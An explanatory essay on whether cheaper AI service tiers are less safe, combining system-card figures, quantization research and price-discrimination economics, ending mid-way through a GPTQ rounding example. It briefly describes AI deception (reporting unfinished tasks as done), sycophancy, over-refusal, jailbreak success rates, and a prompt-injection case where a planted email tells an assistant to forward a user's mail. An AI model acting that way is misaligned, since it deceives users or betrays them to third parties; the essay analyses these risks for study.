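# Do cheaper AI model tiers have weaker safety properties?

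## What a cheaper tier is and what counts as a safety property

Companies that sell access to AI models usually offer several versions at different prices. Each version, including a free one, is a tier. More expensive tiers tend to come with a more capable model, and the top tier with the developer's flagship (the most capable generally available model in a product family). Cheaper tiers run on something that costs less. Buyers expect a cheaper tier to be less capable, but it could also be less safe, in that it might refuse fewer dangerous requests, be easier to manipulate, make more things up, or stray further from what the user asked. People often suspect that this happens without buyers being told.

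In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) that ChatGPT users on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription, would get GPT-5.6 Luna by default. Users on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans got GPT-5.6 Sol. *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Sol as OpenAI's flagship, Luna as its fast, lowest-cost model, and Terra as the model between them.

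The split has continued with newer models. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), Free and Go have run on GPT-6 Luna since October, and the paid plans above them on GPT-6 Sol. *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT* (Schock, 2026) reports that those higher plans moved to GPT-6.2 in November, and that Free and Go users do not get it for now. The GPT-6 family also has a stronger model than Sol, called Astra, so an ordinary paid chat no longer runs on the flagship.

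### Ways of making a service cheaper

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training. Producing each word of an answer takes arithmetic on those weights, so a model with fewer of them costs less to run. A smaller sibling is a model from the same family with fewer weights. Luna is one: OpenAI mentions its "smaller size" in *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August system card. (A system card is a developer's published report of safety tests on a model it releases.)

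In distillation, a developer trains a cheaper student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. The student can perform almost as well as the teacher on ordinary tasks with far fewer weights. If the teacher's outputs contain few examples of how to handle a rare and dangerous request, the student has little to learn that skill from.

Quantization keeps the number of weights the same but stores each one less precisely. Many models use 16 bits per weight. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, studied copies that use 4. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so each weight is rounded to the nearest one. If the permitted values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.2, an error of −0.037, and a weight of 0.461 becomes 0.5, an error of +0.039. Small errors like these, across billions of weights, are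 the only difference between the copy and the full-precision original. In practice, the software picks a new scale for each small group of weights (64 in Kaya's main format), which brings the average storage to 4.5 bits per weight. A model with 3 billion weights then shrinks from about 6 gigabytes to about 1.7.

The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, including the conversation so far, any documents, and the standing instructions from whoever runs the service. A longer window takes more memory and computation. When a conversation outgrows a short window, the service has to drop or summarise some of the text, which may include a user's earlier instruction to leave certain files alone.

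OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes reasoning effort as "the amount of thinking a model uses to work through a problem". Current models can write out many intermediate steps before the visible answer, and every step costs money. In August, Plus and Pro users got a slider to set the effort, while Free users got a button that gives Luna more time on a hard question. Effort may affect safety, since OpenAI holds that reasoning helps a model follow its policies and resist attempts to get around them.

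A developer can also save money by cutting back on the protections around a model, because every filter that checks requests or answers uses computing power. Advertising, by contrast, changes who pays for the service without lowering the cost of running it, so the model behind a free tier with advertisements could be identical to the paid one. The safety concern there is mostly about honesty, particularly whether answers begin to favour the advertiser.

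One tier can combine several of these cost-saving measures, and paid tiers use them too. In late October OpenAI told some Plus and Pro users that a default setting in its Work product might give them GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort instead of GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort. This would replace a stronger model that thinks less with a cheaper one that thinks longer, and it is not obvious in advance which behaves more safely. The model can also change during the day. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a "mini" version of each model took over once a user reached the usage limit, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

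### Safeguards in the model and around it

Model-level safeguards are safe behaviours that the developer trains into the weights. They are present wherever the model is used, and any change to the weights may change them. System-level safeguards are protections added around the model. A typical one is a classifier, a separate program that scores a request or an answer and blocks it if the score is too high.

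For GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists system-level safeguards: classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer halfway through, real-time scanning of certain conversations, and automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across many conversations. It says it serves Sol and Terra with the activity-monitoring classifiers, but doesn't mention Luna. The omission might reflect a decision to save money, or equally a judgement that Luna can do less damage, since OpenAI also says that it adapted the safeguards to each model's capabilities.

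This kind of protection can even be stricter on more expensive models. OpenAI made Sol's cybersecurity filters block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than its earlier filters, and it accepts that they will block some innocent users. Those users can retry their prompt on a less capable model.

Most published scores cover only the model-level layer. OpenAI tests for disallowed content with system-level safeguards switched off, and tests adversarial prompts without the full set of safeguards it uses in production. The August version of Sol did worse on sexual content than the model before it, but OpenAI applies an additional filter in production to keep graphic material from users. The model's score alone therefore understates how well the product protects people. Someone who tries only the product cannot tell which layer provided the protection.

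### The measures

A safety property is a measurable behaviour, and the simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A model that declined every request would score perfectly, so the refusal rate should be paired with a measure of over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. Kaya tested each model for over-refusal with 250 safe prompts and 210 harmless requests written in the style of an attack.

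Counting refusals has become less informative since developers began training models to answer some sensitive questions safely rather than refuse them. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved to what it calls safe-completions, in which the model may answer a sensitive biology question in general terms but leave out the details that would help someone do harm. OpenAI's tables therefore report the share of answers that break none of its content policies, and a model can do well on that measure while refusing few requests.

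A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. The attack success rate is the share of such prompts that produce harmful output. OpenAI reports the reverse, a "defender success rate", for which higher is better.

Prompt injection is an attack on the user in which a third party hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the model will follow them instead of the user's. For example, an assistant summarising an inbox might read a message telling it to forward everything to a stranger. A related property is whether the model stays within the user's instructions when no attacker is involved, which matters most when it acts on a computer.

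Honesty covers at least two things that developers measure separately, deception and hallucination. OpenAI counts an answer as deceptive when it misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or actions, for example by reporting an unfinished task as complete. A hallucination is a confident factual error. A model that knows less can still hallucinate less if it declines to guess more often. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the full GPT-5 reasoning model without web access answered 55% correctly and 40% incorrectly. The cheaper mini version was much less accurate, with 22% correct, but it did better on this measure of honesty, with 26% incorrect, because it declined to guess far more often.

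A change in any of these rates can be given in percentage points or in relative terms, and the two are easy to mix up. In one test by Kaya, a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts (180), and its 4-bit copy complied with 34.8% (139). The fall is 10.3 percentage points (41 of 400 prompts), or 23% in relative terms (41 of 180). The compressed copy happened to comply less in this test, but it also refused more harmless requests.

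When a failure rate is low, a small absolute increase can be a large relative one. Before release, OpenAI replayed past conversations with Sol and estimated that 0.07% of its replies would contain disallowed sexual content, against 0.05% for the older GPT-5.5. That is a relative increase of 40% but an absolute increase of 0.02 percentage points, or two more replies in every 10,000. Over a billion replies, it would mean 200,000 more with disallowed sexual content. Models can also be ranked by their failure rates on deliberately difficult test sets, but OpenAI warns that these rates do not represent how often failures occur in average use.

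### What each comparison can show

Comparing a model with its own compressed copy gives the cleanest evidence about cause. The two share their training and size, so any difference in behaviour is due to compression or chance. Chance can change the result on individual prompts. Kaya also made 8-bit copies, whose rounding is so fine that a standard measure of model quality hardly changed. In a test that forced each reply to begin with compliant words, the verdict on whether the reply was harmful still changed for 3% to 10% of prompts, depending on the model, but the overall rate of harmful replies showed no clear shift. A single prompt that the original refuses and the copy answers is therefore not evidence of harm from compression. Such evidence requires a shift in the overall rate that does not also appear in a lightly compressed copy, such as an 8-bit one. Researchers who study distillation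 can get near this standard, but only by training student models that differ in a single respect.

Luna and Sol are siblings, so a comparison between them is looser. They differ in size and may also differ in training data, the amount of safety training, and whether distillation was used. In August, OpenAI tested both under the same conditions by running its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting in use. Such a comparison can show whether the cheap model behaves worse or better, but not why. The result also applies only to the versions tested. The August Sol went into ordinary chat, while an earlier Sol with the same number stayed in OpenAI's Work and Codex products.

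Comparing whole products comes closest to measuring what a buyer gets, but it makes the cause of any difference hardest to identify. The filters, default reasoning effort, context window, advertising and customers can all differ at once. OpenAI measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or simply agree, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5's fast model. The rate fell by 69% among free users and by 75% among paid users, although both groups got the same new model. The gap may be noise, or it may come from what the two groups talk about, but a tester who saw only the free and paid products could easily have attributed it to the model.

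Developers' announcements also often compare a tier with its own past performance. OpenAI reported that on financial, medical and legal questions, Luna gave answers with a factual error about 62% less often than the model it replaced. That is a real gain for Free users, but it doesn't show how the answers they get compare with those paying users get. *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, acknowledged that the free tier had improved in absolute terms but objected that free users no longer had any access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models.

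### What "quietly" means

A loss of safety is quiet if the developer knows of it and does not disclose it, or if nobody has measured it. Whether users notice it is a separate matter. The Decoder observed that many people miss the difference in quality between tiers because they assume that "ChatGPT is ChatGPT". But OpenAI had announced the split publicly, so the switch to Luna was not quiet in this sense, even if many Free users never heard of it.

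Missing measurements are easier to document than concealment. OpenAI ran its July forecast of real-world violations, based on replayed conversations, only on Sol. In the August card, OpenAI wrote that Sol and Luna both match earlier models on prompt injection, but the table of results has no column for Luna. Coverage may be improving. OpenAI's card for the October models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), covers the two models together and includes sections on jailbreaks, prompt injection, hallucination and deception. Expensive versions can have gaps too. OpenAI did not repeat its safety tests for GPT-5's most expensive setting, which runs more computation in parallel on each question, and took the results for the standard reasoning model as a good enough guide.

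Most developers also do not publish how they make their cheap models, which limits what anyone can conclude about a named product. The training section of OpenAI's July card covers GPT-5.6 as a whole and does not explain how OpenAI made Luna. For the next generation, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* uses the phrase "similar methods as GPT‑6 Astra", which leaves open whether GPT-6 Luna is a distilled student, a quantized model, both, or a small model trained from scratch.

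Controlled experiments mostly use open models, whose weights anyone can download. Kaya's three models have between 3 and 4 billion weights each. Findings from such models apply fairly directly to the compressed copies that people run on laptops and phones. Third parties often make these copies with a single command. Applying the findings to Luna would also require knowing how OpenAI builds and serves it, which outsiders don't know.

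## What the economics of price discrimination predicts about safety

Economists have long argued that sellers may make a cheap version worse than it needs to be so that people who can afford the expensive one don't buy the cheap one instead. A developer with this motive might hold back safety from its cheap tiers, along with speed and capability. This works only if the buyers it wants on the expensive tier care about the missing safety and can tell that it is missing. Some safety properties meet both conditions, but many don't. When one that doesn't is weaker in a cheap tier and the developer hasn't said so, a better explanation is that the developer wanted to save money on protections buyers can't check.

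### Why a seller spoils its cheap version

The French engineer Jules Dupuit described the practice in 1849, in a passage that Anderson and Renault (2008) translate in *Price Discrimination*. Third-class railway passengers sat on bad seats in carriages without roofs. The public blamed greed, since a roof would have cost very little. Dupuit agreed about the cost but thought the railway was trying to stop passengers who could afford second class from travelling third class. The railway hurt the poor, he wrote, in order "to scare the rich". He argued that the company would refuse 100,000 francs from the state to improve the carriages, because better carriages could cost it two million francs in revenue.

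That imagined refusal is a useful test for AI tiers too. A company that was only economising would take the money.

The economist Léon Walras explained that the railways ran third class because they would otherwise have lost travellers to the stagecoach. A low-cost AI plan similarly brings in people who would never pay for the main subscription.

Economists now call this second-degree price discrimination. The seller offers all buyers the same menu and lets them choose. In third-degree price discrimination, the seller bases prices on something it can verify about the buyer, such as a traveller's age. The difference matters because a developer may loosen its safeguards for customers it has vetted rather than for anyone who pays more.

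### How far quality falls

Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, put the idea into mathematics. Each buyer has a number θ, the amount that buyer would pay for one more unit of quality, so a product of quality q is worth θq. Producing it costs the seller c(q), and each extra unit of quality costs more than the last. The seller knows how θ varies across the population but cannot tell what any particular buyer's θ is. Write F(θ) for the share of buyers at or below θ, and f(θ) for the density of buyers at θ. The most profitable menu then follows the rule

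c′(q) = θ − (1 − F(θ)) / f(θ)

The left side is the cost of the last unit of quality. If the right side were just θ, the seller would improve the product until the last unit of quality cost exactly what the buyer would pay for it, which is the efficient level. The subtracted term is the revenue the seller loses on higher plans. Improving the plan for buyers at θ makes it more tempting to everyone above them, so the seller has to cut the prices of the higher plans to keep those buyers. The share of buyers above θ is 1 − F(θ), so quality falls furthest below the efficient level where many buyers are above θ and few are at θ.

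Suppose θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and quality costs q²/2. Then c′(q) = q, F(θ) = θ and f(θ) = 1, and the rule becomes q = 2θ − 1. A buyer with θ = 0.75 gets quality 0.5, although 0.75 would be efficient. The buyer with θ = 1 gets the efficient quality, 1, and pays 0.75 for it. Buyers with θ below 0.5 get nothing, although they would pay more for a little quality than it costs to supply. In this model the top version has the efficient quality and only the lower versions are worse than they should be, whereas Dupuit thought that railways also gave first-class passengers needless luxury.

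The buyer who values quality at 0.75 would get a worse product than the buyer who values it at 1 even if the seller weren't trying to separate them. Only the further drop in quality from 0.75 to 0.5 comes from price discrimination. An outsider comparing two AI tiers sees the whole gap and cannot easily split it this way, so a lower safety score on the cheaper tier is only weak evidence that the seller made it worse in order to price discriminate.

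### Damage that saves no money

Mussa and Rosen's seller saves money by lowering quality. In *Damaged Goods* (1996), Deneckere and McAfee considered manufacturers that make some of their output worse on purpose. The classic case is a laser printer that IBM introduced in 1990, which was much cheaper than its standard one and 50% slower. According to the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017), PC Magazine found that the two printers were identical except for a few extra chips that slowed the cheap one down.

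Some AI safety measures are like the printer's speed. Once a developer has trained a model to resist manipulation, using a version without that training for the cheap tier would not necessarily save money on each answer.

A small example shows when such damage is profitable. Suppose 30% of potential buyers value the full product at 100, the other 70% value it at 20, and serving them costs nothing. At a price of 100, only the first group buys, and the seller earns an average of 30 per potential buyer. At a price of 20, everybody buys, and the seller earns 20 per potential buyer. So without a second version, the seller charges 100 and most people don't buy.

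Now the seller adds a damaged version worth 40 to the first group and 18 to the second, and charges 18 for it. A buyer in the first group would gain 22 from buying the damaged version, so the seller can charge no more than 78 for the full product. Profit is 0.3 × 78 + 0.7 × 18 = 36, which is 6 more than before. The first group pays 22 less than it did, and the second group pays exactly what the damaged version is worth to it, so no buyer is worse off. Deneckere and McAfee pointed out that damaging goods can have this result, which economists call a Pareto improvement.

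For a damaged version worth *a* to the first group and *b* to the second, the same steps give a profit of 30 + *b* − 0.3*a*. Profit rises by 0.3 for each point of value the first group loses to the damage, and falls by 1 for each point the second group loses. The seller therefore wants damage that makes the version much less valuable to high payers but only slightly less valuable to everyone else.

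Damaging a product doesn't raise profit if every buyer loses the same proportion of its value. If both groups lose 10%, the damaged version is worth 90 and 18, and profit is 21. Halving the value for both groups gives 25, which is still below 30. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) proves that if a damaged version costs the same to make and keeps the same fraction of its value for everyone, the seller never gains by offering it, however buyers' valuations are distributed. For the damage to raise profit, the version has to keep a smaller fraction of its value (net of production cost) for buyers who value the full product more. In the profitable example, it keeps 90% for the second group and 40% for the first. With only two groups, this condition is necessary but not sufficient, since *b* must also exceed 0.3*a*.

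The ideal damaged version in this market would be worth 20 to both groups. It would earn the seller 44, as much as if the seller knew each buyer's valuation and charged accordingly. McAfee's closest real example is the discount air fare that requires a Saturday night away, which deters business travellers who want to be home for the weekend but is little inconvenience to most holidaymakers.

In Mussa and Rosen's model, the value of quality is proportional to θ, so the seller gains from lowering quality only when doing so saves money. The two theories therefore cover different safeguards. A filter that uses computing power on every reply fits Mussa and Rosen. A trained-in behaviour that is free to serve fits McAfee. A developer would gain from removing that behaviour only if its high-paying customers missed it far more than the rest.

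Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian turned this into advice for software and information companies in their book *Information Rules* (1998), where they called the practice versioning. They suggested building the best version first and then removing features that some customers value highly and others barely use. Their list of things to vary includes delay, speed, image resolution, technical support and annoyance, nearly all of which a buyer would notice.

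Ghili, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Second-degree Price Discrimination*, restate the condition in a form that a company can measure: a feature is useful for sorting customers if those who would pay more for the product overall also care more about that feature. To test this, the company discounts the basic and premium versions by the same amount. If the new customers this attracts choose the basic version more often than existing customers did, people with a lower willingness to pay care less about the premium feature, and sorting by it may be profitable. Ghili and colleagues tried the method with an international airline, on passengers paying to choose their seats. A developer could do the same with two AI plans that differed only in a safety feature.

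### A hidden loss cannot sort buyers

In McAfee's model, the damaged version's value is what it seems worth to buyers when they choose between versions. If nobody notices the damage, buyers value it the same as the full product, at 100 for high payers and 20 for low payers. High payers then buy the cheap version because it looks just as good as the expensive one, and the formula gives a profit of 30 + 20 − 30 = 20. The seller would earn the same by selling everyone the undamaged version at 20.

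Screening, the economists' term for sorting buyers by what they choose, cannot explain a safety loss hidden from everyone, because a seller with this motive would want buyers to know that the cheap tier is less safe. IBM disclosed its printer's speed but not the chips that slowed it, since buyers needed to know only the speed.

Only the buyers the seller wants to keep off the cheap tier need to see the loss. Suppose business customers test the models and value the damaged version at 40, while casual users notice nothing and value it at 20. Profit is then 38, more than when the casual users could see their loss. So a developer could profit from a safety gap that its large customers understand and its free users don't know about. There would still be evidence of the gap, because the developer would have to mention it in its sales material for businesses.

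A rumour that the cheap tier is unsafe could also separate some high payers from other buyers, because they would avoid that tier whether or not the rumour was true. The seller would then gain nothing by actually making the tier unsafe, at least until enough buyers learned the truth to change the rumour.

A hidden loss of safety can accompany a visible loss of capability. Free ChatGPT users get Luna rather than Sol, and OpenAI says openly that Luna is the less capable model. If a smaller model also happens to resist manipulation less well, customers who pay for the larger one do so for its capability, and the safety loss is a by-product that brings in no extra revenue. Price discrimination would then be an indirect cause of the loss, because it helps explain why the developer offers the smaller model. The developer could repair the safety loss without losing premium customers, and would have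 no commercial reason to refuse if someone else paid for the repair.

### Safeguards that block valuable work

Some safeguards limit what a paying customer can do. A security company may want a model to write working attacks so that it can test a client's network, and a cybersecurity filter may block this. The filter doesn't affect a student who wants help with an essay. Suppose the filtered version is worth 40 to buyers like the security company and still 20 to buyers like the student. The seller charges 20 for the filtered version and 80 for the unfiltered one, and earns 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 20 = 38.

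This damage is more profitable than the version that earned 36, because low payers lose nothing. If developers set safeguards to sort buyers, the cheap tier should have more safeguards than the expensive one. A tester would record a higher refusal rate on the cheap tier and might conclude that it was safer. The filter would have to be selective, though, because general over-refusal that cut the product's value by a tenth for every user would be proportional damage and would lose money.

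OpenAI's cybersecurity filters for GPT-5.6 are stricter on the flagship than on the cheaper models, which goes against the screening prediction, at least for this safeguard. Their strictness depends on what the model can do rather than what the customer pays, as one would expect from a company worried about misuse.

The figure of 38 doesn't account for harm, and criminals can pay for the expensive tier too. If each unfiltered account brought the seller an expected loss of more than 60 in claims, fines and bad publicity, the seller would do better to withdraw the unfiltered version and sell everyone the filtered one at 20. Checking customers' identity and purpose reduces that expected loss, so a developer may want both a high price and a vetting procedure. To tell whether price or vetting matters, one could check whether vetted customers on cheap plans or unvetted customers on expensive plans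 get the looser filters.

Some buyers, such as schools, might prefer the filtered version. Ghili and colleagues show that when enough buyers prefer the version that most people like less, a seller may charge more for it. Charging schools more for the filtered version would therefore be consistent with price discrimination, although it reverses the simple prediction.

### Safety as a premium feature

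Businesses want some kinds of safety for themselves. Suppose a company lets a model read its email and act on what it finds. A prompt injection could make the model send the company's contracts to a stranger. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes has much less to lose. A version with weak resistance to prompt injection might be worth 40 to the company and 18 to the cook, the same values as in the example where profit rose to 36.

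Resistance to prompt injection also meets the visibility condition better than most safety properties. An individual user will rarely see an attack, but a large customer can hire testers, ask the provider for test results or compare published scores. If providers charge more for any safety property, this one is a good candidate.

A developer that used weaker safety in its cheap model to sell more expensive ones would publish the comparison, including the cheap model's worse score. OpenAI's August system card for GPT-5.6 left Luna out of its prompt-injection table. One missing column is weak evidence, but it looks more like inattention or cost-saving than a sales tactic.

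For other safety properties, the relationship may be reversed. People who cannot afford a doctor may rely more on a chatbot's medical answers than richer people do, and so have more need of cautious, correct ones. Ghili and colleagues cite a study of news subscriptions in which the readers who would pay least read the most, with a correlation of about −0.72. If low payers care more about a feature that everyone likes, a seller gains nothing by removing it from the cheap version, and in Ghili and colleagues' model it sells only the version that has the feature. If low payers do value careful medical answers more, which is an empirical question, screening gives developers no reason to make those answers worse in cheaper tiers.

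### Saving money on safety that buyers cannot see

The rival explanation has its own economic literature. In 1970 George Akerlof described a used-car market in which buyers cannot tell good cars from bad, so they pay a price that reflects average quality, and owners of good cars withdraw them from sale. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni wrote about what economists call credence goods, which are services whose quality the customer cannot judge even afterwards, such as a repair that may not have been necessary.

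For an ordinary user, much of AI safety is a credence good, meaning one whose quality is hard to judge even after use. At OpenAI's estimated rates, a person who reads 1,000 replies from each model should expect 0.7 with disallowed sexual content from Sol and 0.5 from GPT-5.5. No individual could detect that difference from experience, but the developer can easily do so by testing at scale.

Michael Spence showed in 1977 that when buyers misjudge how often a product fails, the market supplies the wrong amount of reliability, and that making producers liable for failures can correct this. A seller in that position compares the cost of a safeguard with its own losses from doing without it. Let a filter cost *k* per million replies and prevent *n* incidents. Let each incident cost the company, on average, *l* in compensation, *r* in lost business and *g* in fines. The company saves money by dropping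 the filter if

k > n(l + r + g)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the filter costs $200 per million replies and prevents 20 incidents. If an incident costs the company $5 on average, dropping the filter saves $200 and adds $100 in expected losses, so the company drops it. If each incident also does an average of $50 of harm to the people involved, dropping the filter causes them $1,000 of harm.

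The rule doesn't depend directly on a tier's price, but some of its terms differ between customers. Losing a business account costs more revenue than losing a free user. Businesses also have contracts and lawyers, and they test what they buy. If an incident on the business plan costs the company $15 on average, the filter prevents $300 of losses there for $200. The company therefore keeps the filter on the business tier and drops it from the free tier, without any wish to push customers from one to the other.

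A weaker model may also cause fewer or milder incidents, which lowers *n*. If Luna can do less damage than Sol, it may be reasonable to leave an expensive filter off Luna.

Cost cutting should mostly affect protections that add to the cost of every reply, such as classifiers, long reasoning and human review. Developers have much less financial reason to remove safe behaviour they have already trained into a model. They might still spend less on safety training for a separate small model, but cheap tiers often have very many users, and a one-time training cost is small when spread over billions of replies.

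#### Strangers and the shared brand

Harm to third parties makes the problem worse. When a model helps someone write a convincing scam, the victim is usually not the customer, and the customer may prefer the model that helped. Even fully informed buyers would then not reward the company for a safeguard against scams, so its only reasons to keep one are the law, public pressure and its own conscience. If the victim cannot trace the scam to a particular model, even liability gives the company little reason to prevent it. These incentives favour weak protection on every tier, particularly a free one, where an abuser can open another account for free.

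A brand that covers all tiers also gives the company a reason to keep the free tier safe, because a scandal there can lose it paying subscribers who have never used that tier. In the example, the $5 loss per incident counted only compensation, fines and departing free users. If each incident also cost the company $10 in lost paid subscriptions, the total would be $15, and the filter would be worth keeping on the free tier too. The effect is stronger when the public doesn't distinguish between versions. The Decoder complained that people treat every version of ChatGPT as the same, and this confusion gives OpenAI a reason to prevent incidents with the worse model.

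A company's concern for its brand protects users only from harm that becomes public and that people connect to the company. It should protect them well against a chatbot giving a child shocking advice, for example, because a parent can take a screenshot to a newspaper. It does little to prevent a slightly higher rate of wrong answers to tax questions. A cheap tier could therefore be as safe as the flagship on failures that attract publicity and worse on those that don't, and an average safety score would hide the difference.

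Dupuit's subsidy distinguishes this explanation from screening. If the safeguard became free, a company that had dropped it to save money would restore it, while one that had dropped it to scare richer customers away from the cheap tier would still leave it off. Falling computing costs approximate this subsidy by making filters and extra reasoning cheaper each year.

### What recent models of AI pricing add

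*The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) applies Mussa and Rosen's approach to AI services. In its analysis, buyers have many tasks and value accuracy differently on each. The seller supplies tokens, the fragments of text that providers count to measure usage. More tokens improve the results, with diminishing returns. In principle the seller's problem is too complex to solve, because each buyer's preferences are a long list of numbers that the seller cannot see.

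Under their assumptions, a buyer's list of task values reduces to one number. The version in their slides for the paper uses a parameter σ, between 0 and 1, to describe how slowly returns diminish. With σ = 0.5, a buyer's number is the square root of the average squared value of the tasks. A buyer who values half the tasks at 1 and the rest at 0 has a number of √0.5, or about 0.71. A buyer who values every task at 0.71 has the same number, chooses the same plan and pays the same price. Quality then follows the rule Mussa and Rosen found, and every plan below the top one provides less than the efficient amount.

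In Bergemann and colleagues' model, a clinic with a few critical questions and a marketing firm with many minor ones could end up on the same tier. The model has no separate measure of the consequences of a wrong answer, so the menu cannot offer the clinic more protection and less volume. Bergemann and colleagues don't discuss this implication for safety.

In their model, the seller makes cheaper plans smaller but doesn't deliberately damage them, and it uses the least costly mix of tokens for whatever quality it provides. In *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025), a later version of the work, the buyer in the best contract commits to a budget and spends it on different kinds of tokens at cost. *How should AI be priced?* (2026), an article from the Toulouse School of Economics, compares this with real price lists. Anthropic's plans from $20 to $200 a month give access to the same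 family of models and differ mainly in how much computing a subscriber can use. Someone on the $20 plan can therefore run out sooner without getting a less safe model. OpenAI combines larger allowances with access to stronger models, so a difference in safety between its tiers is more plausible.

The theory applies differently to sales to software developers. According to the article, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge developers a flat price per token, with no subscription or volume discount. In the economic model, a provider prices this way when it wants to maximise total value rather than profit, perhaps to win users early. Such a provider has no reason to push quality below the efficient level, so if its small models are less safe than its large ones, screening is an unlikely cause.

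Competition also limits where the theory applies. A seller needs market power to profit from the costless damage McAfee describes, since in a competitive market a rival would sell the undamaged product at the same price. But competition doesn't always reduce the differences between a seller's offers. Anderson and Renault describe research on American airlines that found wider fare differences after deregulation, and later research that found narrower ones where competition was stronger. When Bergemann and colleagues add cheap open models to their market, sold at the cost of running them, the buyers with the least to spend stop buying from the leading company, and it has to make a better offer to those in the middle. The safety of the cheapest AI that people use may then depend on open models that no leading developer controls.

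*Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) models a provider that sets a price per token and a default amount of reasoning, which the user can accept, change or reject by leaving. At any given price, either no default is acceptable to the user or a range is, and the provider chooses the default within that range that suits it best. The user's benefit in the model is accuracy, measured with two small open AI models on mathematics and science questions. If reasoning also affects safety, a provider could move the default in either direction without users objecting, because they would be judging it by cost, speed and correct answers.

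#### When advertising pays for the cheap plan

*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) adds advertising, which OpenAI includes in its Free and Go plans but not in Plus or Pro. In the model, a plan has a quality q, an advertising intensity α between 0 and 1, and a price. Advertising reduces the quality that the user experiences to q(1 − δα), for instance because an answer favours a sponsor's product or the user withholds information for fear of targeting. It also brings in revenue of λqα + r(α − α²/2), where λ reflects the higher value of advertisements attached to better answers and r is the return that doesn't depend on quality.

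In one case they plot, δ = 0.6, λ = 0.2 and r = 0.15, with buyers and costs as in the earlier example. Without advertising, the buyer at θ = 0.75 gets quality 0.5. With advertising, their formulas give this buyer an advertising intensity of 0.71 and a quality of 0.43, which the advertisements reduce to an effective quality of about 0.24. A buyer at θ = 0.5, who would get nothing without advertising, gets a service with an effective quality of 0.08.

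The buyer at the very top sees no advertisements and gets the same quality as before, but the price rises from 0.75 to about 0.79. The platform can charge about 5% more because the middle plans have become worse alternatives. This is Dupuit's mechanism again, except that the platform earns advertising revenue from the plans it has made worse. Some people at the bottom gain, while everyone in the middle and at the top loses.

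A limit on advertising can help consumers, but a ban may go too far because it removes the money that pays for useful service in the lowest tier. In another case, where advertisements do more damage, Ji and colleagues calculate a total consumer benefit of about 0.032 with no limit, 0.042 with a ban and 0.049 with a cap at 78% of the maximum intensity.

These results depend on users understanding how advertising worsens their answers, and on the platform delivering exactly the plan it announced, which rules out quiet degradation. Ji and colleagues cite research in which users failed to recognise sponsored recommendations in chatbot answers even when these were disclosed. Users who don't notice the steering have no reason to pay to avoid it, so the platform would keep the advertising revenue but lose some of its power to raise the ad-free price. The model also treats quality as a single number,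 so a bias towards sponsors and a slower reply count as the same kind of loss.

### What to look for in the evidence

The older theories and these recent models imply different patterns, and some of the evidence on compression, product families and services in use can distinguish them. Neither the theories nor the models estimate how safe any real tier is. In the table, "by-product" means that a cheaper way of building the model changes its safety without anyone intending it.

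| Explanation | What one should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting buyers by safety they want | The developer advertises a safety gap to business customers, and keeps it when the safeguard becomes cheap | The gap is undisclosed, or the developer closes it once that costs little |
| Sorting buyers by restrictions | The same model refuses more on a cheap plan, and paying more removes the restriction | Filters follow the model's capability, or the customer's vetting, whatever the price |
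| Saving money on hidden safety | Cheap tiers lack classifiers and other protections with a cost per reply, and the developer doesn't say so | Cheap tiers keep costly protections that their users cannot see |
| By-product of a cheaper model | Safety shifts up or down with the method of compression, including in open models that nobody sells in tiers | Compressed copies behave like their originals on the same tests |
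| Protecting a shared brand | Tiers match on failures that make news, and differ more on failures that are hard to trace | The cheap tier is clearly worse on conspicuous failures too |
| Advertising | Answers on plans with advertisements favour sponsors, and ad-free prices rise as those plans get worse | Answers are the same with and without advertisements |

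## What quantization does to safety behaviour in controlled tests

If making a model cheaper to run weakens its safety, the effect should also appear in open models that aren't sold in tiers. Researchers have found safety losses in some quantized copies of these models but not others. Quantizing to 8 bits per weight mostly leaves safety behaviour unchanged. At 4 bits, some copies refuse far fewer harmful requests than the full-precision original, some refuse slightly more, and many barely change. Neither the number of bits nor the quality of a copy's ordinary answers predicts which of these will happen.

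### How the software chooses rounded values

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, rounds each weight separately. But a model multiplies its weights by inputs and adds up the results, so small rounding errors can accumulate or cancel out. More careful methods are designed to keep the sums accurate.

GPTQ rounds the weights in a layer one after another and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the errors so far. Suppose the permitted values are 0.1 apart and two weights, 0.237 and 0.443, always receive an input of 1, so they contribute 0.68 in total. Round-to-nearest turns them into 0.2 and 0.4, which add up to 0.6. GPTQ also rounds the first weight to 0.2, but it adds the lost 0.037 to the second weight, which becomes 0.48 and rounds to 0.5. The total is then 0.7, which is closer to 0.68 even though the second weight is further from its original value.

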